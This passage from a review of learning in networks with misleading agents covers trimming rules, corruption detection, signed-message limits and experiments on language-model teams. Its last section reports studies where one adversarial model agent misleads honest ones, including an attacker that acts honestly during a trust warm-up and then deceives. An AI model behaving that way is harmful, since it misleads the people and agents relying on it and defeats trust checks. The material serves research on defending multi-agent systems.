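This was designed for honest agents whose true states may differ. In the paper's example, agents 1 and 2 are in state θ₂ and agent 3 is in state θ₃, but agent 1 cannot tell θ₂ from θ₁ using its own data. Agent 1 eventually gives two thirds of the weight to itself, one third to agent 2 and none to agent 3, so it can learn from agent 2 which of the two states it is in.

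Agents with uninformative data make the network vulnerable to false evidence. With two hypotheses, an agent whose readings are equally likely under both gives the same weight to a neighbour whose data support "open" as to one whose data support "shut". Informed honest agents still listen to the uninformed one, so false evidence can reach them through it. A deliberate liar can spread false evidence more easily by sharing a πₖ that agrees with its neighbours' and putting the false evidence only into the averaged belief.

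*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Observation Reuse and Soft Switching* (Bhotto and Tay, 2018) presents a way to reduce the damage from misleading agents without identifying them. Agents reuse some of their most recent observations, which speeds up learning. Several networks also update their beliefs independently, and a weighted average combines their results to limit the effect of agents with corrupted likelihoods. In simulations of finding a location and making recommendations to a group, these methods did better than two existing learning rules.

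Some agents mislead because they have had too little training data to know their own likelihoods. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Gaussian Uncertain Models* (2019) describes *uncertain* likelihoods, which compare the probability of a new reading given the training trials with its probability given no trials. Suppose a sensor showed "open" in eight of ten trials with an open valve. If every rate of correct readings was equally plausible beforehand, the two probabilities of another "open" reading are 0.75 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.5. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials the ratio would be 1.6, and without any trials it would be 1, so an untrained agent contributes nothing. Hare, Uribe and co-authors applied uncertain models to malicious agents in 2019. According to Ntemos and colleagues, that work distinguished weak malicious agents, which only manipulate their likelihoods, from strong ones,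 which can also filter out what honest agents send.

More recent work focuses on the threshold at which an agent should reject a neighbour. In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025), agents receive a noisy trust score for each neighbour in every round and add up the scores. Malicious neighbours attack only in some rounds, and their expected score drops only in those rounds. If they attack often enough, the gap between their totals and those of honest neighbours eventually outgrows the noise. Suppose the expected score drops by 0.2 during an attack, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a neighbour attacks in one round out of ten. The gap then grows by an average of 0.02 a round and takes about 2,500 rounds to reach twice the standard deviation of the noise in a total. If the neighbour attacked in every round, this would take about 25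 rounds.

*Resilient Tracking with Strongly Malicious Agents* (2026) shows that honest agents can choose a threshold strict enough to exclude every malicious neighbour after a finite number of rounds, but that it may exclude honest neighbours too. How different the two kinds of neighbour appear depends on how noisy each agent's observations are, so an honest agent with a poor sensor can be excluded.

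### Networks whose members report on one another

Suppose agents can judge their neighbours and report the results to a central agency. Corrupt agents may report anything and may coordinate their reports. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, asked which networks let the agency work out who is truthful, assuming truthful agents never make mistakes.

More than half of the agents must be truthful. Otherwise the corrupt agents can mirror the honest ones, so that each half vouches for its own members and accuses the other. Identifying every corrupt agent also takes many links, because each agent needs at least as many auditors as there are corrupt agents. Alon and colleagues found that classifying nearly all agents takes far fewer. A fixed number of links per agent is enough, however large the network, provided the network is a good expander, meaning that every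 small group has many neighbours outside it and any two large groups have a link between them.

A simple procedure suggested by the proof keeps only the links on which both agents call each other truthful. Every connected piece that remains is either entirely truthful or entirely corrupt, because a truthful agent never calls a corrupt one truthful. In a good expander, nearly all truthful agents belong to a single piece. If truthful agents outnumber corrupt ones by a sufficient margin, this piece contains more than half the network, so it must be truthful. Its members' reports then show whether almost every other agent is truthful or corrupt. With only a bare truthful majority, the agency can still find the answer in principle, but the problem becomes NP-hard.

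A few agents can remain unclassified even in a good network. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (2019), which studies truthful agents who sometimes report wrongly, gives the example of truthful agents whose neighbours are all corrupt, so nobody trustworthy can vouch for them.

Corrupt agents are much harder to identify in networks that break apart easily. In a ring of 10,000 agents, for example, corrupting every hundredth agent leaves 100 stretches of 99 agents. If one whole stretch is also corrupted, its members can vouch for each other and accuse the agents at either end, just as the members of every honest stretch do. The agency can't tell which stretch is corrupt, so it can't be certain about any of the 9,801 truthful agents, even though only 199 are corrupt. Alon and colleagues prove that the same kind of attack works on all large planar networks, which are those that can be drawn on paper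 without crossing links.

For networks between these extremes, *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2018) defines a critical number as the size of the smallest group of corrupt agents that can prevent the agency from identifying any truthful agent. If the number of corrupt agents is at most half the critical number, the agency can quickly find at least one truthful agent, even without knowing the critical number. Choosing whom to corrupt is hard for the attackers because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find such a group whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

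Jin and colleagues say real corruption is still hard to expose because honest auditors make mistakes, the central agency may itself be corrupt, and powerful institutions may answer only to each other. Their example is a corrupt triangle of "President", "Congress" and "Houses" that nobody outside it can audit.

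## How many misleading agents can the best procedure withstand?

Honest agents can protect themselves without working out who is misleading them if they combine reports in a way that limits the influence of any small group. Engineers design such procedures to withstand Byzantine agents, which may send anything to anyone. In the simplest case, every sensor reports directly to a central office, so there is no network.

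### When a central office can learn nothing

Suppose the office receives one report, "open" or "shut", from each of many valve sensors with p = 0.8, and an attacker controls a share α of them. Marano, Matta and Tong worked out in 2009 which invented reports do the most harm in this kind of system. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, studied attackers who don't know the state of the valve and can only reverse what their own sensors show. When the valve is open, honest sensors report "open" 80 per cent of the time and reversed ones 20 per cent. The office should therefore expect these shares of "open" reports:

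- 0.8 · (1 − α) + 0.2 · α if the valve is open;
- 0.2 · (1 − α) + 0.8 · α if it is shut.

With α = 0.3 the shares are 62 and 38 per cent, so the office can still learn the truth from enough reports. With α = 0.5 both shares are 50 per cent. The reports then look the same in either state, so the office can only rely on its prior probabilities. Kailkhura and colleagues call such an office "blind". They proved that attackers need at least half the sensors to blind it, however good the sensors are. Attackers who reverse only three quarters of their reports would need two thirds of the sensors.

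Attackers who control less than half can sometimes do more harm by reversing only some reports than by reversing all of them. If they don't know the office's decision rule, they can still try to make as many reports wrong as possible on average. At p = 0.8, they do this by reversing every report unless one state is more than four times as probable as the other beforehand. In that case, they do best to reverse only the reports that name the more probable state.

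The figure of one half also depends on what the attackers know. If they know the valve's state, they can all report the opposite, "shut" when it is open and "open" when it is shut. The expected share of "open" reports is then the same in both cases when 0.8 · (1 − α) = 0.2 · (1 − α) + α, which gives α = 0.375. This matches the threshold for averaging when the misleading agents report the false signal every round, because in both systems the false reports then cancel the honest agents' surplus of correct reports.

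If every sensor reports many times, the office can keep a separate record for each and detect one that always reports "shut". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes such a defence, which isolates any sensor whose reports deviate from the statistics of honest ones. To avoid detection, attackers must imitate honest sensors in the opposite state. If half the sensors do this, the office finds that half the records fit "open" and half fit "shut", whichever is true. If fewer do, the larger group is honest. With long records, the limit is therefore one half again, even for attackers who know the truth. In machine learning, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) likewise assumes that attackers control less than half of the agents, which learn by trial and error and send their results to a server.

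### Discarding extreme reports

In a network, an agent hears only from its neighbours, and it receives beliefs instead of raw readings. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, let the agents trim what they hear. Every honest agent knows an upper limit f on the number of Byzantine agents, but not who they are. For each pair of hypotheses, it does the following in every round:

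1. It collects its neighbours' log-belief ratios and sorts them.
2. It discards the f largest and the f smallest.
3. It averages the remaining ratios with its own.
4. It adds the log-likelihood ratio of all the readings it has taken so far.

Suppose an agent has five neighbours, f = 1 and a log-belief ratio of 1.2 in favour of the truth. Four neighbours are honest and report 0.9, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1. The fifth is Byzantine and can report any value.

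| Fifth neighbour's report | Average of all six ratios | Average after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −165.5 | 1.28 |
| −20 | −2.13 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 4.53 | 1.58 |

The agent discards a report of −20 as the smallest and the honest 2.1 as the largest. It then averages 0.9, 1.4, 1.6 and its own 1.2. A report of −1,000 would have the same effect. Whatever the Byzantine neighbour sends, the result stays between 1.28 and 1.58. The honest ratios alone average 1.44.

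If a false report survives the trimming, the agent has discarded f larger reports. At most f agents are Byzantine, and one of them sent the surviving report, so at least one of the larger reports is honest. By the same reasoning, at least one honest report is smaller. The false report therefore lies between two honest ones and has the same effect as some weighted average of them. This means Byzantine agents can influence a given round only by changing whose honest evidence counts.

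Su and Vaidya used this to write each honest agent's new ratio as a weighted average of honest agents' ratios plus its own evidence. This is the familiar recursion, but with weights that change each round. They proved that if the network meets a condition on its links and data, then with probability one, every honest agent's ratio of the truth to any false hypothesis grows without limit. The proof gives almost no information about how fast the ratios grow, because the minimum weight it guarantees for certain honest agents' evidence is a constant below one, raised to an enormous power. In a fully linked network of 15 agents with f = 4, the exponent exceeds 10²⁹.

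The fourth step makes beliefs look more decisive than they are. An agent adds its whole history again in every round, so its ratio grows with the square of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, its first reading has been counted 100 times and its latest only once. For Gaussian readings, this uneven weighting loses as much information as discarding a quarter of the data.

### Enough neighbours and enough sources

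Trimming also removes honest reports, so the network needs extra links. With f = 1, each agent in a ring discards the reports from both its neighbours, and the outer agents in a star can't use reports from the centre, their only neighbour. These agents would have to learn from their own readings alone.

Su and Vaidya's requirement applies to every reduced network, meaning any network left after removing all the Byzantine agents and up to f more incoming links from each honest agent, in any combination. Each reduced network must contain exactly one group whose members can all reach one another but hear from nobody outside the group. Together, these members must be able to tell every pair of hypotheses apart. Every other agent then depends on this group for its information. Su and Vaidya showed that no rule based on reaching consensus can work under a weaker condition.

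A network of 15 fully linked agents satisfies the condition when f = 4. At least 11 agents are honest. If there are exactly 11, each has ten honest neighbours and can lose four of them, so it still hears at least six. A group that hears nobody outside itself must then have at least seven members, and two separate groups would need 14 agents. If f were 5, ten honest agents could split into two groups of five that never hear each other. In general, full linking satisfies the condition only if there are more than 3f agents.

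At least 2f + 1 agents need informative data, so that the honest ones among them always outnumber the Byzantine ones. In the same example, if only eight of the 15 agents have sensors that can tell "open" from "shut", and four of those eight are Byzantine, the seven honest agents with useless sensors can form a group that hears nobody else, and they learn nothing. If nine agents have useful sensors, at least five of them are honest, so any group of seven honest agents includes at least one with a useful sensor.

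With more than two hypotheses, trimming a whole belief is harder than trimming one ratio, because a belief can be extreme in many directions. Su and Vaidya first tried a rule based on Tverberg's theorem. Given (m+1)f + 1 beliefs over m hypotheses, an agent can always divide them into f + 1 groups so that one point is a weighted average of the beliefs in every group. Byzantine agents can contaminate at most f groups, so at least one group contains only honest beliefs, and the common point is a weighted average of them. But with three hypotheses and f = 4, this rule needs 17 beliefs, more than a network of 15 agents has. In a fully linked network of 100 agents, each agent would have to process more than 10¹⁸ different sets of 17 beliefs in every round. Comparing the hypotheses in pairs, as in the four steps above, avoids this problem, and the work per round grows only with m² · n · log n, where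 n is the number of agents.

*Distributed Learning with Adversarial Agents Under Relaxed Network Condition* (Vyavahare, Su and Vaidya, 2019) showed that a reduced network may contain several groups that hear nobody else, rather than just one, as long as each group can identify the truth from its own members' data. For example, two clusters of good sensors might be joined by a single link, which trimming could ignore in every round. The clusters might never agree on an arbitrary number, but both can still learn the truth. The paper proved that this weaker condition is sufficient and left open whether it is necessary. The proof covers the computationally demanding rule based on Tverberg's theorem and doesn't extend automatically to simple trimming.

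### Passing on the lowest belief

*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) replaces averaging with a minimum rule. Each agent keeps a private belief, based only on its own readings, and a shared belief. In every round, it updates its shared belief by taking, for each hypothesis, the lowest of its private belief, its previous shared belief and its neighbours' shared beliefs, then rescaling the results to sum to one. When an agent can rule out a false hypothesis from its own data, its belief in that hypothesis keeps falling, and the low value spreads to everyone the agent can reach.

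If all agents are honest, every false hypothesis loses belief at least as fast as the single best-informed agent could reject it alone. Under averaging, uninformed agents slow this down. In one simulation only one of five equally central agents had informative data, and geometric averaging rejected the false hypothesis at a fifth of that agent's own rate. Doubling the number of agents halved the speed of averaging and left the new rule's speed unchanged. (As Scala and colleagues found for this kind of rule, faster beliefs don't mean fewer mistakes.)

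One Byzantine agent can ruin the basic version by reporting zero belief in the true hypothesis, because everyone then adopts that zero. Mitra and colleagues added trimming to prevent this. For each hypothesis, an agent discards the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' beliefs, then takes the lowest of the remaining beliefs and its own private belief. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours uses only its private belief.

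Four of the five neighbours in the trimming example are honest, and their ratios correspond to beliefs of 0.71, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.89 in the truth. The Byzantine neighbour reports practically zero. Suppose the agent's own readings give 0.77. Without trimming, the agent's belief in the truth would also fall to practically zero. With trimming, the lowest remaining values are 0.71 for the truth and 0.17 for the false hypothesis, which rescale to a belief of 0.81 in the truth.

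The network condition can be understood as a spreading process. For a given pair of hypotheses, the process first marks every agent whose own data can tell them apart. It then repeatedly marks any agent with at least 2f + 1 marked neighbours. If this marks every agent for every pair of hypotheses, all honest agents learn the truth with probability one. The process can't mark any further agents unless at least 2f + 1 agents have informative data to begin with. A computer can check the condition quickly even for a large network.

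The limit f here applies to each honest agent's neighbourhood instead of the whole network. With f = 1, a large network can contain hundreds of Byzantine agents, as long as no honest agent has two of them as neighbours.

The guaranteed learning speed is much lower with Byzantine agents than without them, because it then depends on the weakest honest agent with informative data instead of the best. If those agents' sensors range from p = 0.55 to p = 0.9, the guarantee falls from 1.76 nats a round to 0.02. The guarantee is a lower bound, so the agents may learn faster.

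Mitra and colleagues tested the trimmed rule with nine agents, three hypotheses and f = 1. Only three agents could tell the first hypothesis from the second, the smallest number the theory allows. From round 20, a Byzantine agent reported a belief of 0.1 in the true hypothesis and 0.45 in each of the other two. Agents using linear or geometric averaging failed to recover, whereas those using the trimmed rule learned the truth. The attack was mild because the Byzantine agent sent everyone the same message and never changed it. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence for the rule than the simulation.

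### The best possible result with signed messages

Trimming and the lowest-belief rule are two of many possible procedures. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, found the best result that any procedure can achieve if agents sign their messages. A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it, so agents can pass on one another's signed messages but can't change or forge them without being detected. A Byzantine agent can still sign invented readings, because a signature doesn't show that a message is true.

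In this model, each agent takes T readings, and the agents then exchange messages for as many rounds as they like. One honest agent, v, must decide between two hypotheses. Up to f other agents are Byzantine, and they may know which hypothesis is true, see every reading and coordinate their lies. As T grows, v's probability of error under the worst possible attack shrinks roughly like e^(−E·T). E is called the error exponent, and a good procedure makes it as large as possible.

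Without Byzantine agents, the best exponent is the Chernoff information of the data. If a reading x has probability P₀(x) under one hypothesis and P₁(x) under the other, this is

C = the largest value of −ln Σ P₀(x)^(1−s) · P₁(x)^s

where s ranges from 0 to 1 and the sum runs over all possible readings. The evidence rate measures how fast beliefs move, whereas Chernoff information measures how fast mistakes become rare. For the valve sensor, the largest value is at s = 1/2, which gives

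C = −ln( 2 · √(p(1−p)) )

At p = 0.8, one sensor's Chernoff information is −ln 0.8, or 0.223, so each additional reading cuts the probability of error by about a fifth. For several independent sensors of this kind, the Chernoff information is the sum of their individual values.

Now suppose 15 fully linked agents all have sensors with p = 0.8, and f = 4. If v could trust everyone, the exponent would be 15 × 0.223 = 3.35. One might expect four liars to cost four sensors' worth of data, but they can cost eight. Suppose that after many readings, four agents' records look typical of a shut valve and another four look typical of an open one. There are two explanations:

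- The valve is open, and the first four agents are lying.
- The valve is shut, and the second four agents are lying.

The liars can make the eight records follow the same distribution under both explanations, so v learns nothing from them, even though four of the eight agents are honest. Only the other seven agents, including v, are honest under both explanations. This means v has to decide from their data alone, and the exponent falls to 7 × 0.223 = 1.56.

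Mallick and Chebolu proved that this kind of ambiguity sets the limit in any network. The best exponent is the Chernoff information that remains after the worst pair of competing explanations of who is faulty:

E = the smallest value of C(S), over all choices of F₀ and F₁

Here F₀ is a possible set of faulty agents if the first hypothesis is true, and F₁ is a possible set if the second is true. Each contains at most f agents. S contains the agents that are honest under both explanations and whose evidence can still reach v. No procedure can do better, because the Byzantine agents can imitate the rival explanation so closely that everything v receives depends on which hypothesis is true only through the readings of the agents in S.

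A procedure that reaches the limit has all agents sign their readings and forward everything they have received, for n − 1 rounds in a network of n agents. Then v decides as follows:

1. It lists every explanation, meaning a hypothesis together with a set of at most f faulty agents, that is consistent with the messages it has received.
2. It compares each explanation under one hypothesis with each explanation under the other, using only the readings of agents in S for that pair.
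3. It chooses the hypothesis of an explanation that wins all its comparisons. Two explanations with different hypotheses can't both do so.

The true explanation is always on the list, and when v compares it with a rival, v leaves out the real Byzantine agents' data. Those agents therefore gain nothing by exaggerating. Under averaging, four Byzantine agents out of 15 could mislead everyone at p = 0.8 by exaggerating, but with this procedure four can only slow v down.

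The table shows how the limit changes with f in the network of 15. The last column, calculated from a bound by Mallick and Chebolu, gives the number of readings per agent that guarantees v an error probability below 1 per cent.

| f | Sensors that still count | Error exponent | Readings per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3.35 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.45 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.56 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 20 |
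| 7 | 1 | 0.22 | 21, all its own |

The exponent never falls below 0.22, because v can always rely on its own sensor. With f = 7, v can safely use only its own readings, so the other 14 agents add nothing to the guarantee. If v had no useful sensor, it could learn the truth only if more than 2f other agents had one, which is the same number that the trimmed rules require.

### How sparse networks lose more

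Byzantine agents can discredit others in both fully linked and sparse networks, but they can prevent v from hearing them only in a sparse one. To find which agents still count for a given pair of explanations, Mallick and Chebolu delete every agent that is faulty under both, and every link between an agent that is faulty only under the first and one that is faulty only under the second. Under either explanation, one end of such a link is Byzantine and can pretend that nothing came through. Any agent that is no longer connected to v no longer counts, even if it is honest.

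They illustrate this with six agents and f = 1. Agents v, a and b are all linked to one another, and a chain of three more agents, c, d and e, hangs from a. Three agents have good sensors, worth 8 units of Chernoff information each, and the other three have sensors worth 1 unit each. If b, c and d have the good sensors, the limit for v is 9 units. If c, d and e have them, it is only 2, because a Byzantine agent at a cuts v off from all the good data. If every agent were linked to every other, the limit would be 11 units in both cases. So how well a network withstands Byzantine agents depends on where the good data are as well as on the number of links and paths.

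If 15 valve sensors form a ring and one agent is Byzantine, v loses two sensors' worth of data, the same as in a fully linked network, because messages can go round the other way. Two Byzantine agents, one on each side of v, can cut it off completely. The formula then gives an exponent of 0.22, compared with 2.45 in the fully linked network. In a star, a Byzantine centre cuts off every outer agent.

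On the ring with f = 1, trimming leaves each agent with only its own readings, because it must discard both neighbours' reports. With signed messages, 13 of the 15 sensors still count, because a neighbour that forwards someone else's readings can withhold them but can't change them.

### What the protection costs

The procedure that reaches the limit requires far too much communication and computation for a large network. With 15 fully linked agents, it takes only 14 rounds and at most 2,940 messages from honest agents, but each message contains copies of earlier messages, which contain copies of still earlier ones. Mallick and Chebolu leave open whether short messages would be enough. To reach a decision, v may have to make more than two million comparisons, because there are 1,471 possible sets of up to four faulty agents. With 100 agents and f = 20, the number of possible sets exceeds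 10²⁰. Mallick and Chebolu also proved that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no exact method of calculating the limit can keep the running time manageable as f grows, even if all the informative sensors are identical. Trimming needs little more than sorting, which is a good reason to use it where the network has enough links.

All these procedures need a value for f in advance, and setting it too low or too high causes problems. Suppose the agent with five neighbours assumes f = 1, but two of them are Byzantine and report −20, while the honest three report 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6. The agent discards one −20 and the 1.6, and its average drops to −4.1. With f = 2, it would have kept only the middle report, 0.9, and its average would have been a safe 1.05. But if all five neighbours are honest, an agent using f = 2 discards four good reports in every round.

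Allowing for liars therefore slows learning even when every agent is honest. If all 15 agents are honest but v allows for four liars, the proof by Mallick and Chebolu guarantees their procedure an exponent of 2.45, whereas full trust would give 3.35. The effect grows steeply as the suspected share of liars approaches one half. In *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, Hu, Wang and Chen (2026) used trimming for agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs and tell their neighbours how each option has performed. Their bound on an agent's losses is proportional to 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the share of Byzantine neighbours the agent has to allow for. This factor applies whether or not any neighbour lies, and it rises from 1.25 at α = 0.1 to 10 at α = 0.45.

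The exact limit also depends on assumptions that a real network may not meet. The set of Byzantine agents must stay the same throughout, messages between honest agents must arrive on time, and agents' readings must be independent given the hypothesis. If one vibration disturbed several valve sensors in the same round, the formula would not apply. An attacker who steals five agents' signing keys counts as five Byzantine agents, so f has to allow for stolen identities.

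Honest agents with rare evidence are the most likely to be ignored. Suppose one of an agent's five neighbours has a sensor that can detect a leak, and its log-belief ratio in favour of a leak is 20. The other four neighbours and the agent itself have no relevant data, so their ratios are zero. Plain averaging would give 3.3, a belief of about 0.96 in the leak. With f = 1, the agent discards the 20 and remains undecided, however much evidence its neighbour collects. A better procedure wouldn't help, because a liar could send the same messages when there is no leak. If at most 2f agents can detect the leak, an agent without its own evidence can't both rely on them and be safe from f liars. The only remedies are to give more agents the relevant sensors or to tolerate fewer liars.

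## Do trained agents, language models and people behave as the theory predicts?

The agents in the theory are designed to average one another's beliefs. No designer fixes how trained agents, language models and people respond to others, so only experiments can show how far the results apply to them. The three predictions easiest to test are that a misleading agent does more damage in a central position, that agents with strong evidence of their own are harder to mislead, and that extra rounds of communication can make a group less accurate.

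### Agents that learn by trial and error

In *Fake News in Social Networks*, Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) trained ten agents to judge whether a claim was true. Each agent received one private signal at the start, a noisy number that averaged 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, with a variance of 1. In each of 20 rounds, every agent saw its neighbours' previous choices, endorsed or opposed the claim, and earned a reward if its choice was right. The agents were small neural networks with memory. They learned for themselves how to use their neighbours' choices, over 50,000 practice games, through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards.

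An agent that relied only on its own signal would be right 69 per cent of the time, and one that saw all ten signals would be right 94 per cent. The trained agents' accuracy began near 69 per cent and approached 94 per cent, so they had learned to pool information without being given a rule for it.

Aymanns and colleagues then shifted one agent's signal by 3 in the wrong direction, as targeted advertising might. On average, an honest signal supplied 0.5 nats of evidence for the truth, while the shifted one supplied 2.5 nats against it. The nine honest agents together still supplied more evidence, 4.5 nats. An observer who added up all ten signals without knowing about the shift would have been right 74 per cent of the time, about 21 percentage points less than without the shift.

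How much accuracy the agents themselves lost depended on which agent the adversary manipulated. In a star network, manipulating one agent lowered accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and targeting the central agent did the most damage. In a network built to resemble a social network, with a few well-connected agents, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points. In one run on that network, seven of the ten agents started with the right answer, but all ten ended with the wrong one.

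Centrality does not explain everything, though. In a one-way ring, all agents are equally central, yet learning failed altogether when the adversary manipulated a random member. This is probably because each agent hears from only one other and learns about those further back only through that agent's choice, so a single manipulated agent interrupts the flow of honest information.

The agents in these runs had never met an adversary in training. When Aymanns and colleagues trained a new population with one present, manipulation lowered its accuracy by at most 12 points and sometimes not at all. These agents had learned to be more cautious about their neighbours' choices. They were tested against the same kind of attack they had trained on, so the result doesn't show that they could resist a new kind. The paper also doesn't report how much this caution lowers accuracy when nobody is misleading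 them.

Manipulating an agent whose original private signal was weak did about twice as much damage as manipulating one chosen at random. Attacks were also more effective when the target's neighbours had weak signals.

Agents can lose accuracy without any adversary if they are rewarded too much for agreeing. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents whose reward depended partly on conformity. On two social-media networks, accuracy dropped sharply once the reward for conformity passed a certain level. One suggested explanation is that agents without a private signal guessed immediately, and their guesses outweighed the information that others had.

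### One misleading agent in a team of language models

Teams of language-model agents usually exchange written answers and reasons over several rounds. Research in 2024 established that such teams are vulnerable. One early study, NetSafe, found that the structure of the network affects how well a team withstands several kinds of attack, according to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026). Huang and co-authors found that hierarchical teams were the most resilient to faulty members. Other researchers showed that manipulated knowledge could spread through benign agents. Later studies systematically vary the attacker's position and compare the results with mathematical models.

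In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Each team had five honest agents and one attacker that kept defending a wrong answer. The teams discussed 100 multiple-choice questions that call for common sense and 100 about which software tool suits a request. After ten rounds, the researchers counted how many honest agents had switched from the right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that every honest agent got right when there was no attacker.

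On average, 65 per cent of honest agents switched when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33 per cent when all agents were linked to each other, and 24 per cent when the attacker was an outer member of a star. Without the attacker, accuracy on these questions would have been 100 per cent, so an attacker at the centre reduced it to at most 35 per cent. The three arrangements ranked in the same order across the model families, although some models were much easier to mislead than others.

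Abedini and colleagues explain why position matters with the Friedkin–Johnsen model of partly stubborn agents. Let ψ be the weight that an honest agent's final opinion gives to others, and w the weight that honest agents give to the attacker. The final opinions of honest agents then move towards the attacker's by a fraction

- ψ, if the attacker is at the centre of a star;
- wψ / (1 − ψ(1 − w)), if everyone is linked to everyone.

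With ψ = 0.6 and equal attention to five neighbours, these fractions are 0.60 and 0.23, and the corresponding average for an attacker on the edge of a star is 0.11. If honest agents had no attachment to their first opinion, ψ and all three fractions would be 1, so the attacker would win from any position, as in ordinary averaging. The measured rates vary less with position than these fractions do, but the rates count changed answers, whereas the model describes shifts in opinion.

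Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence. The system's owner scored every agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers and told the agents how much to trust one another. The table shows the share of honest agents misled, averaged over the three positions.

| Model | No defence | Trust fixed after warm-up | Same defence, attacker honest during warm-up | Trust also updated later, same attacker |
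|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The defence worked well unless the attacker behaved honestly during the warm-up. In that case, the results were far worse than with no defence, because the honest agents were told to follow whoever had earned the most trust. Updating trust on a random fifth of the later questions undid most of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. The method also needs questions whose answers the owner already knows.

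A misleading agent's influence can come from what it knows as well as from its position in the network. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied teams in which each member had seen only part of what happened. Teams could piece the facts together when everyone was honest, but they were substantially less able to when a member with key evidence deceived them. Adding observers without first-hand evidence made teams less likely to agree on the false account, but left them uncertain rather than leading them to the true one. This fits the theory, under which agents are a risk when nobody else can replace their information.

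Central agents can also spread honest mistakes. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) studied a network that agents running Gemini-3.5-Flash had formed among themselves. False statements by central agents spread faster and reached more of the network within five rounds than those by agents at the edge, which often went no further. True information also spread better from the centre, as the theory would suggest.

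In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ability of a network's central agent matters. Seven agents checked 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, and the central agent combined their verdicts. With GPT-4o at the centre and the weaker GPT-3.5 in one of two outer branches, the combined verdict was right 82 per cent of the time. With GPT-3.5 at the centre and GPT-4o in one branch, accuracy fell to 77 per cent, so stronger outer agents did not make up for a weaker centre.

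The GPT-3.5 centre also agreed with 81 per cent of the verdicts from GPT-3.5 and 69 per cent of those from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was right more often. Han and colleagues suggest that a model is more receptive to reasoning like its own. However, two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would agree more often than two different models would, even without communicating. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether GPT-3.5's reasoning influenced the centre more than GPT-4o's did.

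### Does an agent's own knowledge protect it?

In most of these experiments, an agent's private evidence is whatever its model learned in training. Stronger knowledge seems to help. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic puzzles, the accuracy of the agents' first answers was the best predictor of the team's accuracy after a debate. Abedini and colleagues found that honest agents told to be more stubborn and persuasive generally resisted the attacker better, though Ministral, the smallest model, improved only a little.

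An agent that resists others more strongly also resists them when they are right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested six methods of reducing conformity. Each model first answered alone and was then told that several other models unanimously preferred a different answer. All six methods fell on a single trade-off line, so the more a method helped models keep right answers against wrong peers, the less likely they were to accept corrections. Similarly, the rules that discard extreme reports can also discard reports from an honest agent with rare evidence.

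The results of Han and colleagues suggest that an agent does best when it considers both its own verdict and its neighbours'. They gave an agent's own verdict weight α and each neighbour's weight 1 − α, then scaled each weight by the confidence stated with that verdict. In a star of GPT-3.5 agents, the central agent was right 67 per cent of the time when it used only its neighbours' verdicts (α = 0), 80 per cent at α = 0.75, and 75 per cent when it used only its own (α = 1).

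The centre gave its own verdict a weight of 0.75 and each of its six neighbours' verdicts a weight of 0.25. If all seven agents were equally confident, its own verdict therefore had only 0.75 / (0.75 + 6 × 0.25), or one third, of the total weight. The agents had to use this formula to combine verdicts, so the experiment shows which balance works well with it but not which balance language models would choose themselves.

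A model can give in to a majority without changing its underlying belief. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had yielded to a majority and found that the activations still represented the premise behind each agent's original answer. In one test, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers fell in later rounds, to 30 and then 44 per cent, while answers read from its activations were still right 66 to 69 per cent of the time. For other models, reading activations did not reliably improve the group's accuracy. Even so, the gap between stated answers and activations is a clear departure from the theory, in which an agent always shares the belief it holds.

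### Do more rounds make the answer worse?

In the theory, extra rounds help honest agents because each round brings new data. Language models debating a fixed question usually have no new data to add. They can correct one another's mistakes in the first few rounds, but after that they mostly repeat and reweigh the same information.

Extra rounds of debate accordingly have small measured effects. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found no significant benefit from longer debates, although larger teams did better. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as debates continued, and fell slightly on a set of mathematics problems. Increasing the team from two agents to six raised accuracy on those problems from 53.4 to 56.6 per cent.

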